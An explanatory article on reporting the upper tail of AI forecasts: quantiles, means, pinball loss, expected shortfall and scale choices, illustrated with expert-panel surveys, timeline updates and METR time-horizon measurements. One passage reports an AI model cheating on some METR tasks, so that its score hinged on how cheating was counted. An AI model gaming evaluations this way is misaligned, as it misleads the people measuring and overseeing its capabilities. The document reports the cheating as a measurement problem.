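# Reporting the upper tail of AI forecasts: quantiles, expected shortfall and expectiles, and how far they hold with little data

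## AI forecasts as probability distributions, and what their upper tail is

A forecast distribution is the set of values an uncertain quantity might take and the probability that a forecaster, panel or model assigns to each. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often publish only the middle of the distribution, such as the year by which they think machines have an even chance of matching human professionals. The upper tail is the low-probability end, where AI is more capable, arrives sooner or does more harm than the forecaster expects. Statisticians and economists describe such tails with quantiles (cut-off values), expected shortfall (the average beyond a cut-off) and expectiles (averages that weight the values above and below them differently). AI forecasters already publish quantiles, but applying expected shortfall and expectiles to AI is still mostly a proposal.

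Most AI forecasts are about how capable AI will be on a given date, when it will reach a given milestone, or how much harm it will do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a monthly survey that has gathered all three kinds of forecast. Its respondents are experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The first three rounds included 339 experts.

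*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from spring 2026. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Panellists also forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median answer was 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers losses from cybercrime. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects victims to report $70 billion of losses to the FBI in 2031, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025, and sees a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

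The probabilities come from one person's judgement, from a panel like this one, or from a model that carries a trend forward. In practice, forecasters mix these sources. For example, the AI Futures Project, a group that regularly revises its published predictions, puts personal estimates into a trend model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The update forecasts the arrival of the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Its simplest model starts from how much AI speeds programmers up. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently doubles their speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings,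 or about 21 months, so the model's forecast is May 2028.

This calculation gives a single date for each set of inputs. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group worked out from staff surveys at the AI company Anthropic, the date is November 2027. Repeating the calculation thousands of times with different plausible inputs produces a distribution of dates. Each of the three authors then weighted the results of several such methods to produce his own overall forecast.

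None of these sources has much of a track record. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and found that it lacks resolved forecasts. Without them, nobody can check calibration, that is, whether events forecasters call 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time.

### Reading a distribution

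Two common ways to draw a forecast distribution are the density curve and the cumulative curve. A density curve is higher where outcomes are more likely, and the area under it between two values is the probability that the outcome falls between them. A cumulative curve shows, for each value x, the probability that the outcome is x or less, so it rises from 0 towards 1 as x grows.

The p-quantile is the smallest value at which the cumulative probability reaches p. The median is the 0.5 quantile. A percentile is a quantile with p expressed in hundredths, so the 90th percentile is the 0.9 quantile. For AGI, the panel's median expert put the 25th percentile at 2039, the 50th at 2050 and the 75th at 2065.

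Those three dates assume that AGI arrives, and the median expert gave only an 80% probability to AGI before 2100. Someone who held exactly these views would put 0.8 × 25% = 20% on AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Their unconditional median would therefore fall after 2050.

A forecaster can also give the probability of passing a set threshold, which is called the exceedance probability. The panel's median expert gave a 62% probability that a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For the cybercrime question, the panel instead estimated the amount that had a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, so the $93 billion is a 75th percentile.

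### Which end is the upper tail

In forecasts of capability or harm, the worrying outcomes are large numbers, so the upper tail is on the right of the distribution. In forecasts of arrival dates it is on the left, because an early date means fast progress. The 90th percentile of speed therefore corresponds to the 10th percentile of date. If a forecaster sees a 10% chance that a milestone arrives by June 2027, it arrives by then only in the fastest 10% of the futures that forecaster considers possible.

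The two kinds of forecast are in fact two views of the same thing. Write T for the date on which AI first reaches a capability level c, and C(t) for the highest level that any AI has reached by date t. Since a record never falls,

P(T ≤ t) = P(C(t) ≥ c).

The probability that AI reaches a given capability level by some date equals the probability that its capability on that date is at or above that level (the exceedance probability). A panel that forecasts both arrival dates and capability levels can give inconsistent answers, and comparing these two probabilities would reveal the inconsistency.

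In a forecast of when an AI capability will arrive, it is easy to mistake the late tail for the upper tail because the late tail is longer and more conspicuous. Lifland's own forecast for the Automated Coder has its 10th percentile at June 2027, its median at January 2030 and its 90th percentile at October 2070. On a density plot, the long tail extends to the right for four decades and represents slow AI progress. The upper tail, in the sense that matters for safety, represents fast progress and covers the short period from August 2026, when the forecast appeared, to the summer of 2027.

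Forecasts with similar middles can have very different tails. A tail is "heavy" when values far from the centre remain comparatively likely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares estimates of total risk in a ransomware scenario at three levels of AI capability. It shifts each distribution to a common median and rescales it by the width of its middle half, so that only the shapes differ. The human experts' distributions grew heavier-tailed as the assumed capability rose. Estimates from language models that played the part of experts had no such pattern. The human pattern makes sense, since the experts had the least evidence about the highest level, which lies beyond anything they had observed.

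### One forecaster's uncertainty and a panel's disagreement

The range of experts' answers is different from the uncertainty about the outcome, though readers often confuse the two. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland put their medians for the Automated Coder at November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, a spread of just over two years, but Lifland's own range from 10th to 90th percentile covers 43 years. Anyone who saw only the three medians would think Lifland far surer of the date than he is.

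Murphy and colleagues separate disagreement between the experts on their panel from each expert's own uncertainty. One question was what share of American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030, and the median expert's answer was 18%. The experts disagreed, with a quarter giving a median of 9% or less and a quarter giving one above 30%. Each expert also gave a 25th and a 75th percentile, and the medians of those were 9% and 28%, which roughly shows how unsure a typical expert was. The two ranges are similar here only by coincidence, since experts could all give the same median while each being very unsure, or could each be confident in very different medians.

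To combine both, the authors average the experts' distributions into one pooled distribution, whose middle half runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, wider than either range. Its variance splits exactly in two:

variance of the pool = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

On this question, 53% of the variation came from the experts' own uncertainty and 47% from disagreement between them. The middle half of a pooled distribution is fairly reliable, but its tails depend on the shape the analysts assume for each expert's distribution beyond the percentiles the expert gave.

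Graphs can show this distinction too. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends shading the middle half of respondents' individual cumulative curves. A wide band then shows that respondents disagree, while an individual curve that rises slowly shows that the respondent is unsure.

### The time horizon and two invented forecasts

Forecasts of capability need a scale, and the best-known one comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR researchers, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) among them, proposed the 50% time horizon: the length, in human working time, of software tasks that an AI completes with 50% probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the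 task's length (for some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate). An AI then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the curve is

log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t,

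where t is the human time, p the probability of success, and α and β are numbers fitted for each AI. Setting p to one half gives a time horizon of 2^(α/β). For GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, it comes to about 4 minutes.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long it can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The measure doesn't extend to work in general, because the tasks are self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 50% in "50% time horizon" is a success rate on these tasks, whereas the 50% that defines a median forecast is a probability about the future. A forecast of the 50% time horizon can therefore have a 90th percentile.

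By November 2026 the tasks in the older set had become too short for the newest models, and METR had warned since May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that leading models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in the original paper. Starting from 40 hours, the length would reach about 400 hours after a year at the faster rate and about 130 at the slower one. The starting point is also uncertain, because METR (2026) put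 the error on its measurements at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for models near the limit of the task set.

A small example makes it possible to compare ways of summarising such a spread. Forecasts A and B each consist of ten equally likely values for the time horizon at some future date, in hours:

| Forecast | Nine values in common | Last value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 25, 30, 40, 60 | 100 |
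| B | 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 25, 30, 40, 60 | 1,000 |

The numbers are invented, and most are below what leading models can already manage. The two forecasts differ only in the top tenth. The most extreme outcome is an AI that handles two and a half weeks of human work in A and about half a working year in B. Under the definition of a quantile above, both forecasts have a median of 20 hours. The probability of exceeding 50 hours is also 20% in both, but the probability of exceeding 200 hours is zero in A and 10% in B. Each tail summary is computed for both forecasts in later sections.

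### What the tail changes in a decision

Suppose a regulator starts work in August 2026 on a safeguard that takes 18 months to build and has to be in place before the Automated Coder arrives. It would be ready in February 2028. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder is January 2030, almost two years after that, but his 10th percentile is June 2027, eight months before it. His forecast therefore puts the chance that the safeguard comes too late between 10% and 50%. Kokotajlo's median is November 2027, so his forecast puts that chance above 50%.

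Whether to pay for a faster programme depends on that chance. If p is the chance, C the extra cost of hurrying, and L the loss from being late, a regulator who weighs costs by their probability should hurry when p × L is greater than C. At p = 10%, the regulator should hurry if the loss is more than ten times the cost. This rule doesn't use the median, and nobody can work out p from the median alone. Two forecasters who both give a median of 2030 might put the chance of an arrival before the safeguard is ready at 1% and 30%.

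Lifland and colleagues' forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a regulator who expects governments to slow it down should use a figure lower than 10%. Sarma and colleagues advise planners not to argue over precise probabilities at all. They want agencies to prepare for plausible and consequential scenarios, including short timelines, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This is reasonable advice for deciding which scenarios deserve a plan, but it helps less in deciding how much to spend on each, which requires at least an implicit estimate of p.

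A single percentile also doesn't show how far beyond it the outcome could fall. For the Automated Coder, that range is small, because the 10th percentile is only ten months after the forecast's publication. The panel's cybercrime forecast has no such limit on its upper side. Experts put a one-in-four chance on losses of $93 billion or more, and the average loss in those cases might be $100 billion or $500 billion. An insurer would hold very different reserves for those two averages.

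## What the mean reports and when it fails

The mean of a forecast distribution is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Insurers start from it because, over many similar policies, the mean loss is roughly what each policy costs them. In forecasts A and B every value has a probability of one tenth, and the nine values in common add up to 230 hours, so

mean of A = (230 + 100) / 10 = 33 hours

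mean of B = (230 + 1,000) / 10 = 123 hours.

B's mean is almost four times A's, although nine outcomes in ten are identical. This sensitivity to the last value makes the mean attractive to anyone worried about the upper tail, but it is also the reason for most objections to the mean.

### What a mean leaves out

None of B's outcomes is close to the mean of 123 hours. Nine are 60 hours or less, and the tenth is 1,000 hours, which contributes 100 of the mean's 123 hours. A forecaster certain of 123 hours would have the same mean but would see no chance of an AI passing 200 hours, while B gives a 10% chance. That difference matters to someone designing a safeguard that fails at 200 hours.

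Surveys can have the same problem. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by AI Impacts. One question was about "full automation of labour", the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents put the probability of having reached that point near zero and another put it near one. The average falls between the two groups, and few respondents gave a probability close to it.

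The mean can agree with the median even when opinion is split. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard audience's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. Before the event, the mean was 50.5% and the median was in the 40–60% band. An audience mostly divided between people near 10% and people near 90%, with a few in the middle, could have produced the same two figures.

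No single number shows the shape of a distribution, and the median leaves out more than the mean does, since it is 20 hours for both A and B. Someone who sees B's mean of 123 hours next to its median of 20 learns that a few large values are pulling the mean up. The objection therefore applies only to publishing a mean alone.

### When the mean is infinite

Arrival dates raise a harder problem. Let T be the wait, in years, until AI reaches some milestone. The mean wait is

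mean of T = ∫₀^∞ P(T > t) dt,

which adds up, over all future years, the probability that AI still hasn't reached the milestone. If a forecaster gives 1% to "never", that probability always stays at 0.01 or more. Every century then adds at least one more year to the total, which grows without limit. This happens even if the other 99% is on next year, so an infinite mean tells a planner nothing about how soon the milestone might come.

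One solution is to split the forecast in two: the probability that the milestone arrives before some cut-off year, and the date if it does. The date then always has a finite mean, but quoting that mean without the probability can mislead. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to the five outcomes in the middle column below, and then decides that an arrival in 2080 is really "never":

| | Before | After |
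|---|---|---|
| Equally likely outcomes | 2030, 2040, 2050, 2080, never | 2030, 2040, 2050, never, never |
| Mean date if it arrives | 2050 | 2040 |
| Mean date, counting "never" as 2100 | 2060 | 2064 |
| Mean date, counting "never" as 2200 | 2080 | 2104 |

Although the forecaster has only become more doubtful, the mean arrival date, given that the event happens, moves ten years earlier. If the analyst counts "never" as the end of a planning period, the mean moves later, as it should, but it then depends heavily on which end date the analyst picks.

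A quantity that is always finite can also have an infinite mean if its upper tail is heavy enough. For example, suppose a quantity is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger value x with probability x^(−1/γ), where the tail index γ measures how slowly extreme outcomes become rarer. Its mean is 1/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1, and infinite otherwise. The mean is 2 when γ is 0.5, 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, while the median only rises from 1.4 to just under 2. When γ is close to 1, a small error in γ can change the mean tenfold, and γ is hard to estimate from few observations.

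No incident can destroy more than exists, so damage has a cap and its mean is finite. But the mean then depends partly on the cap. With γ equal to 1, raising the cap from a thousand to a million increases the mean from 7.9 to 14.8.

Even capability forecasts can include infinity. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder. They added that people disagree strongly about the extent to which time horizons grow superexponentially, with each doubling easier than the last. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take ten times as long as the first, or three years if the first took 3.6 months. An infinite time horizon makes sense as a forecast, because it describes an AI that succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. But a forecaster who gives this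 path any probability above zero has an infinite mean time horizon for every date after those three years.

### Hours or doublings

The mean also depends on the scale. Suppose an analyst measures A's ten values in doublings from one hour, by taking base-2 logarithms. Their mean is 4.67 doublings, or 25.5 hours, compared with an ordinary mean of 33 hours. The same calculation for B gives 32 hours, compared with 123. B's mean is almost four times A's when the values are averaged in hours, but only about a quarter larger when they are averaged in doublings and converted back to hours.

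Both calculations are correct. The step from 100 to 1,000 hours is 90 times as large as the step from 10 to 20 when measured in hours, but only 3.3 times as large when measured in doublings. METR already averages on the logarithmic scale when it takes the geometric mean of people's completion times. The choice of scale can matter even more for waiting times. The mean wait from 2026 is infinite in the "before" column above. If the analyst instead averages speeds (one divided by the wait, so that "never" counts as zero) and converts the result back to a wait, the answer is about 13 years.

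Probabilities have the same ambiguity. AI Impacts compares two forecasters who say 1% and 10% with two who say 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary means are 5.5% and 5.05%, so a tenfold difference in one forecast barely changes the mean. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 3.2% and 1.0%. That method makes sense only if very small probabilities can be taken literally, and it fails when respondents answer 0% or 100%, as many did in the survey.

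The choice of scale is much less arbitrary when a decision depends on the forecast, because the decision usually determines which scale to use. A regulator who cares about dollars of damage should average dollars of damage. Suppose an AI causes harm only if its time horizon is above 200 hours, and the harm then costs $10 billion. Applying this rule to B's mean of 123 hours gives a loss of zero. But under B the chance of exceeding 200 hours is 10%, so the mean loss is $1 billion. The regulator can't get this figure from the mean time horizon on either scale.

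### Half a million years

The raw answers to the 2023 survey show what averaging years can do in practice. The survey asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of full automation of labour. It also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tabulates the answers, in years:

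| Milestone | Probability | Mean | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of labour | 10% | 508,000 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Full automation of labour | 50% | 784,000 | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Full automation of labour | 90% | 1,010,000 | 35 | 100 | 500 |
| High-level machine intelligence | 10% | 41.2 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| High-level machine intelligence | 50% | 1,310 | 7 | 20 | 50 |
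| High-level machine intelligence | 90% | 457,000 | 15 | 50 | 100 |

These are means across respondents, not means of one person's forecast distribution. Each answer in the first row is a respondent's 10th percentile, the early end of their forecast, yet the mean of those answers is half a million years.

About 85% of respondents gave 100 years or less, so together they contribute at most 85 years to the mean. The rest comes from the other 15%, who must have averaged about 3.4 million years. Some of them may have typed a very large number to mean "never".

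The other half of the respondents gave the probability of reaching each milestone within a set number of years:

| Milestone | Within | Mean | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of labour | 10 years | 6.0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Full automation of labour | 20 years | 12.3% | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Full automation of labour | 50 years | 24.7% | 0% | 10% | 60% |
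| High-level machine intelligence | 10 years | 18.3% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| High-level machine intelligence | 20 years | 34.7% | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| High-level machine intelligence | 40 years | 54.6% | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The mean does much better here because no answer can be above 100%, so no single respondent can dominate it. For full automation within ten years, the mean of 6% reflects the minority who thought it possible, while the median of zero would suggest that there is nothing to prepare for. This is also why AI Impacts averages probability curves rather than years to get its headline date for high-level machine intelligence, a 50% chance by 2047.

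AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next round of the survey, from 2024. Even with that many people, one extreme answer could still distort an average of years. If all 1,580 answered a question, one answer of a billion years would add about 633,000 years to the mean.

The 2023 answers are now mainly of historical interest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up, which is a less demanding milestone than full automation of labour. They give the chance of arrival by a date, which stays meaningful however much probability is left for "never".

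### What speaks for the mean

The strongest reason to keep the mean is that cost-benefit decisions need it. The regulator's rule in the previous section is to hurry when the mean loss, p × L, is greater than the cost, C. The median can't replace the mean here, because a disaster with a 10% chance of happening has a median loss of zero, however bad it would be.

On the 2023 survey's question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across 1,321 answers. Since half of the answers were 5% or lower, the other half must have averaged at least 27%. A planner who gives every respondent equal weight should use 16.2%, because that is the probability in the pooled distribution, though equal weights may not be justified.

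Means also add up across risks. Suppose a government faces ten independent risks, each with a 10% chance of a $10 billion loss. Each risk has a mean loss of $1 billion, so the mean total loss is $10 billion. The median loss from each risk is zero, so the medians add up to zero. But the chance of at least one loss is 65%, and the median total loss is $10 billion.

The means can be added even if the risks are linked, so the total doesn't show whether they are. If all ten disasters happen together or not at all, the mean total is still $10 billion, but the government has a 10% chance of losing $100 billion at once. A government that could absorb one $10 billion loss but not ten needs to know whether the losses would come together. Economists can partly deal with this by giving ruinous losses extra weight before averaging. But someone has to choose the weights, and the weighted mean still depends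 on probabilities in the far tail, where forecasters have the least evidence.

### When a mean is enough

A mean is a fair summary when the outcomes are bounded and roughly symmetric. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. The midpoint of that range is 2.15 on a linear scale and 1.97 on a logarithmic one, so "about twice" is a reasonable summary if METR sees little chance of values far outside the range.

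For forecasts like B, which are finite but very uneven, readers need the median as well as the mean. They also need the probability of exceeding any threshold that matters to them, such as B's 10% chance of passing 200 hours. The mean is still the right input for losses that rise in proportion to the outcome.

For arrival dates, a forecaster who thinks "never" is possible should replace the mean with the probability of arrival by each of several dates, including early ones. The same applies to losses or capabilities whose tail index could plausibly be 1 or more. Any finite set of observations or simulated outcomes will still have a finite average, so calculating one doesn't reveal that the true mean is infinite. That average may also keep jumping as new extremes come in.

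## Quantiles and the scale on which AI capability is measured

A forecast with an infinite mean can still have finite quantiles. A forecast that gives a 5% chance to an infinite time horizon can have a 90th percentile of 60 hours, because a quantile depends on how much probability lies on each side of it, not on how far away the outcomes are. If F(x) is the probability of an outcome at or below x, the p-quantile is the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ p.

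In forecast A, each of the ten values has a probability of 0.1, so F reaches 0.9 at the ninth value and the 90th percentile is 60 hours. The definition needs the word "smallest" because any number between 60 and 100 hours also has 90% of A's probability at or below it. Some software instead interpolates across such gaps. The default method in NumPy, a Python library, gives 64 hours for A and 154 for B. Anyone who summarises a handful of scenarios should therefore say which rule they used.

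### Pinball loss

A quantile is also the best answer to a guessing game. A forecaster names a number q and later pays a penalty, the pinball loss, that depends on the outcome x:

loss = p × (x − q) if x is above q

loss = (1 − p) × (q − x) if x is at or below q.

With p = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9 for each hour the outcome is above the guess and 0.1 for each hour it is below. The penalty for guessing too low is nine times the penalty for guessing too high by the same amount, so the forecaster should guess high, but not arbitrarily high.

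To find that point, raise the guess by one hour, and suppose no outcome lies in between. Outcomes above the guess have a total probability of 1 − F(q), and each now costs p less. The others have a total probability of F(q), and each costs 1 − p more. The expected loss changes by

(1 − p) × F(q) − p × (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − p.

The expected loss therefore falls as long as F(q) is below p and rises once F(q) is above it. It is lowest where F reaches p, which is the p-quantile. For forecast A and p = 0.9:

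| Guess (hours) | Total excess over the guess | Total shortfall below it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 155 | 25 | 14.2 |
| 40 | 80 | 150 | 8.7 |
| 60 | 40 | 310 | 6.7 |
| 80 | 20 | 490 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 670 | 6.7 |
| 120 | 0 | 870 | 8.7 |

At 60 hours, for example, the loss is (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 310) / 10 = 6.7. It stays at 6.7 up to 100 hours because of the gap in A.

Forecasters minimise their expected pinball loss by reporting the quantile they actually believe, so quantiles are elicitable, and pinball loss can rank rival forecasts once the outcomes are known. Quantile regression, the method behind growth-at-risk, minimises the same loss but lets the quantile depend on current conditions.

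Forecasters do publish quantiles of the time horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisits a January 2026 forecast of the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours, the median 24 and the 80th percentile about 40. Suppose the longest measured horizon at the end of the year is 40 hours, roughly the working week that METR's November update suggests. The loss on Cotra's 80th percentile would be zero, and the loss on a rival's 80th percentile of 80 hours would be 0.2 × 40 = 8. If the result were 100 hours instead, the losses would be 0.8 × 60 = 48 for Cotra and 0.8 × 20 = 16 for the rival. A single result is weak evidence about either forecaster, and METR has changed its tasks since January, so a proper comparison would need many questions with agreed measurements.

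### What the 90th percentile leaves out

The 90th percentile of forecast B is also 60 hours. Its last value is 1,000 hours instead of 100, but that value was already above the quantile, so increasing it doesn't change the quantile. The lowest achievable pinball loss rises from 6.7 to 87.7, but people report the quantile and not the loss.

The 95th percentile does separate the two forecasts, at 100 and 1,000 hours. But a more detailed forecast would also have outcomes beyond the 95th percentile, and that quantile would not reflect how large they are. Quantiles can also jump when probabilities change slightly. If B's highest value had a probability of 11% instead of 10%, and its lowest value were one percentage point less likely, its 90th percentile would go from 60 hours to 1,000. Publishing several quantiles makes such a jump visible.

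An exceedance probability gives the same information as a quantile, but starts from the value instead of the probability. If the 90th percentile is 60 hours, the chance of passing 60 hours is 10%. The exceedance probability therefore also leaves out the size of extreme outcomes. B's chance of passing 200 hours would still be 10% if its last value were 10,000.

The exceedance probability is more useful when a particular threshold matters, as with the safeguard that fails at 200 hours. Otherwise, a quantile stays useful for longer, because AI may soon pass whatever level the forecaster picked, and the probability of exceeding that level is then no longer informative.

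Exceedance probabilities are also easier to combine than quantiles. If one expert holds forecast A and another holds B, their pooled chance of passing 200 hours is 5%, the average of 0% and 10%. Their 95th percentiles average 550 hours, but the 95th percentile of the pooled distribution is 100 hours.

### Changing the scale

The main advantage of quantiles for AI forecasts is that they don't depend on the units of capability. Let g be any continuous, strictly increasing conversion from one scale to another, such as from hours to doublings. An outcome is at or below x on the old scale exactly when it is at or below g(x) on the new one, so the two events have the same probability. Therefore

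p-quantile of g(X) = g(p-quantile of X).

Averages have no such property. Here are four summaries of forecast B, first calculated in hours, and then calculated in doublings and converted back:

| Summary of B | Calculated in hours | Calculated in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20 | 20 |
| 90th percentile | 60 | 60 |
| Mean | 123 | 32 |
| Average of the top fifth | 530 | 245 |

The expected shortfall in the last row more than halves, although the forecast is the same. Expectiles also change, since the mean is the expectile that weights deviations above and below it equally. Exceedance probabilities stay the same if the analyst converts the threshold along with the outcomes.

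This property is more than a convenience, because people don't agree on the right unit for AI capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure is an interval scale, one on which a step of one unit always means the same improvement. Lewis gives the example of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6, whose time horizons METR put at about 5 and 12 hours. If capability were proportional to hours, this one release would have been a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. But the time horizon doubled only about 1.3 times between these two models, compared with about six times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

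The best-known alternative has the same weakness. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one number. It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The fit finds the values of all three that best match the observed scores. Epoch AI then sets the zero and the unit by convention, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

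With a equal to 1, going from a score of 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those sizes come from the S-shaped curve in the formula, and Lewis notes that other curves can fit the scores about as well. Changing the curve would stretch some parts of the index and squeeze others, but would mostly keep the models in the same order. Quantiles can be converted to the new scale after this kind of change because they depend only on order.

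When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, if the 90th percentile of a forecast is ten times the median in hours, it is about 17 points above the median in ECI. If the median were 166 points, the 90th percentile would be about 183, or 1.1 times the median. Both ratios are correct, but the second depends on where Epoch AI set the zero of its scale.

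Quantiles are guaranteed to carry over from one scale to another only if the conversion keeps every outcome in the same order. If the people METR timed were all slower than typical professionals by the same factor, correcting for this would change every quantile by that factor, and the models would keep their ranks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that the factor would be 2.3 if the systematic error were as large as the spread between individuals.

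In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Models cheat to different extents, so the choice of scoring rule can change their ranking, and converting the results to another scale can't reverse that change.

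### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public data, which cover 26 AIs and 228 tasks, with several attempts by each AI at each task.

As their baseline, Nguyen and Fithian use a simpler version of METR's formula in which all AIs share the same β. METR (2026) had tried this version in a research note on its modelling assumptions and found that it predicted unseen tasks better. Their own first model keeps the shared β but replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible function of it:

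log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β f(log₂ t).

Here f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. It can never fall, and it is the same for all 26 AIs. If METR's assumption were correct, f would be a straight line.

The second model uses item-response theory, which statisticians developed to estimate the ability of exam candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. It gives each task its own difficulty:

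difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect.

METR's task set has 79 families of similar tasks. The model allows tasks from different families to differ in how hard they are for AI, even if they take people equally long. It also allows an AI's repeated attempts at the same task to have similar results. The baseline treats attempts as independent and predicts that an AI will either always succeed or always fail on about 60% of its tasks, whereas the actual figure is 83%.

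Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by splitting the families into five groups and predicting each group with a model fitted to the other four. They used four scores. Two assess the predicted success probabilities, and the other two assess the 50% and 80% time horizons directly. The score for the 80% time horizon is lopsided in the same way as pinball loss, with a penalty of 0.8 for a failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for a success on a longer one. They calculated each score with three ways of weighting the tasks, and both new models did better than the baseline in all 12 comparisons.

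The improvement came mostly from AIs of the GPT-4 era, whose time horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual AIs, the difference is too uncertain to establish, and for the strongest AIs, the three fitted curves are nearly identical.

The weaker AIs benefit because f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Elsewhere, f is close to the straight line that METR assumes. Some of the revised time horizons are outside METR's published 95% confidence intervals.

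What "the 90th percentile is ten times the median" means depends on how difficulty rises with the time a task takes a human. Suppose, with invented numbers, that difficulty rises by only 0.1 per doubling of human time between 3 and 30 minutes, and by 1 per doubling above that. A forecast with a median of 3 minutes and a 90th percentile of 30 minutes then covers 0.33 units of difficulty, while one with a median of 30 minutes and a 90th percentile of 5 hours covers 3.3 units. The ratio is the same, but the second forecaster is ten times as unsure about what AI will be able to do. The 90th percentile in minutes converts to the 90th percentile in difficulty, but the ratio of two quantiles in minutes doesn't determine how far apart they are in difficulty, so a forecaster should give both values and not just their ratio.

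In the reanalysis, the second model estimates an ability (α) for each AI. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the second model's own time horizons do. METR's time horizons therefore work well as an index of ability, even where the number of minutes is inaccurate.

Today's leading models are far above the flat stretch, so it has little effect on their time horizons. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the line should stay straight for tasks longer than those in the data, which end at 30 hours. If a forecast for next year had a median of 100 hours and a 90th percentile of 1,000, both figures would be beyond that point. Going from 100 hours to 1,000 could be as easy as going from 3 minutes to 30, or much harder than any tenfold increase so far.

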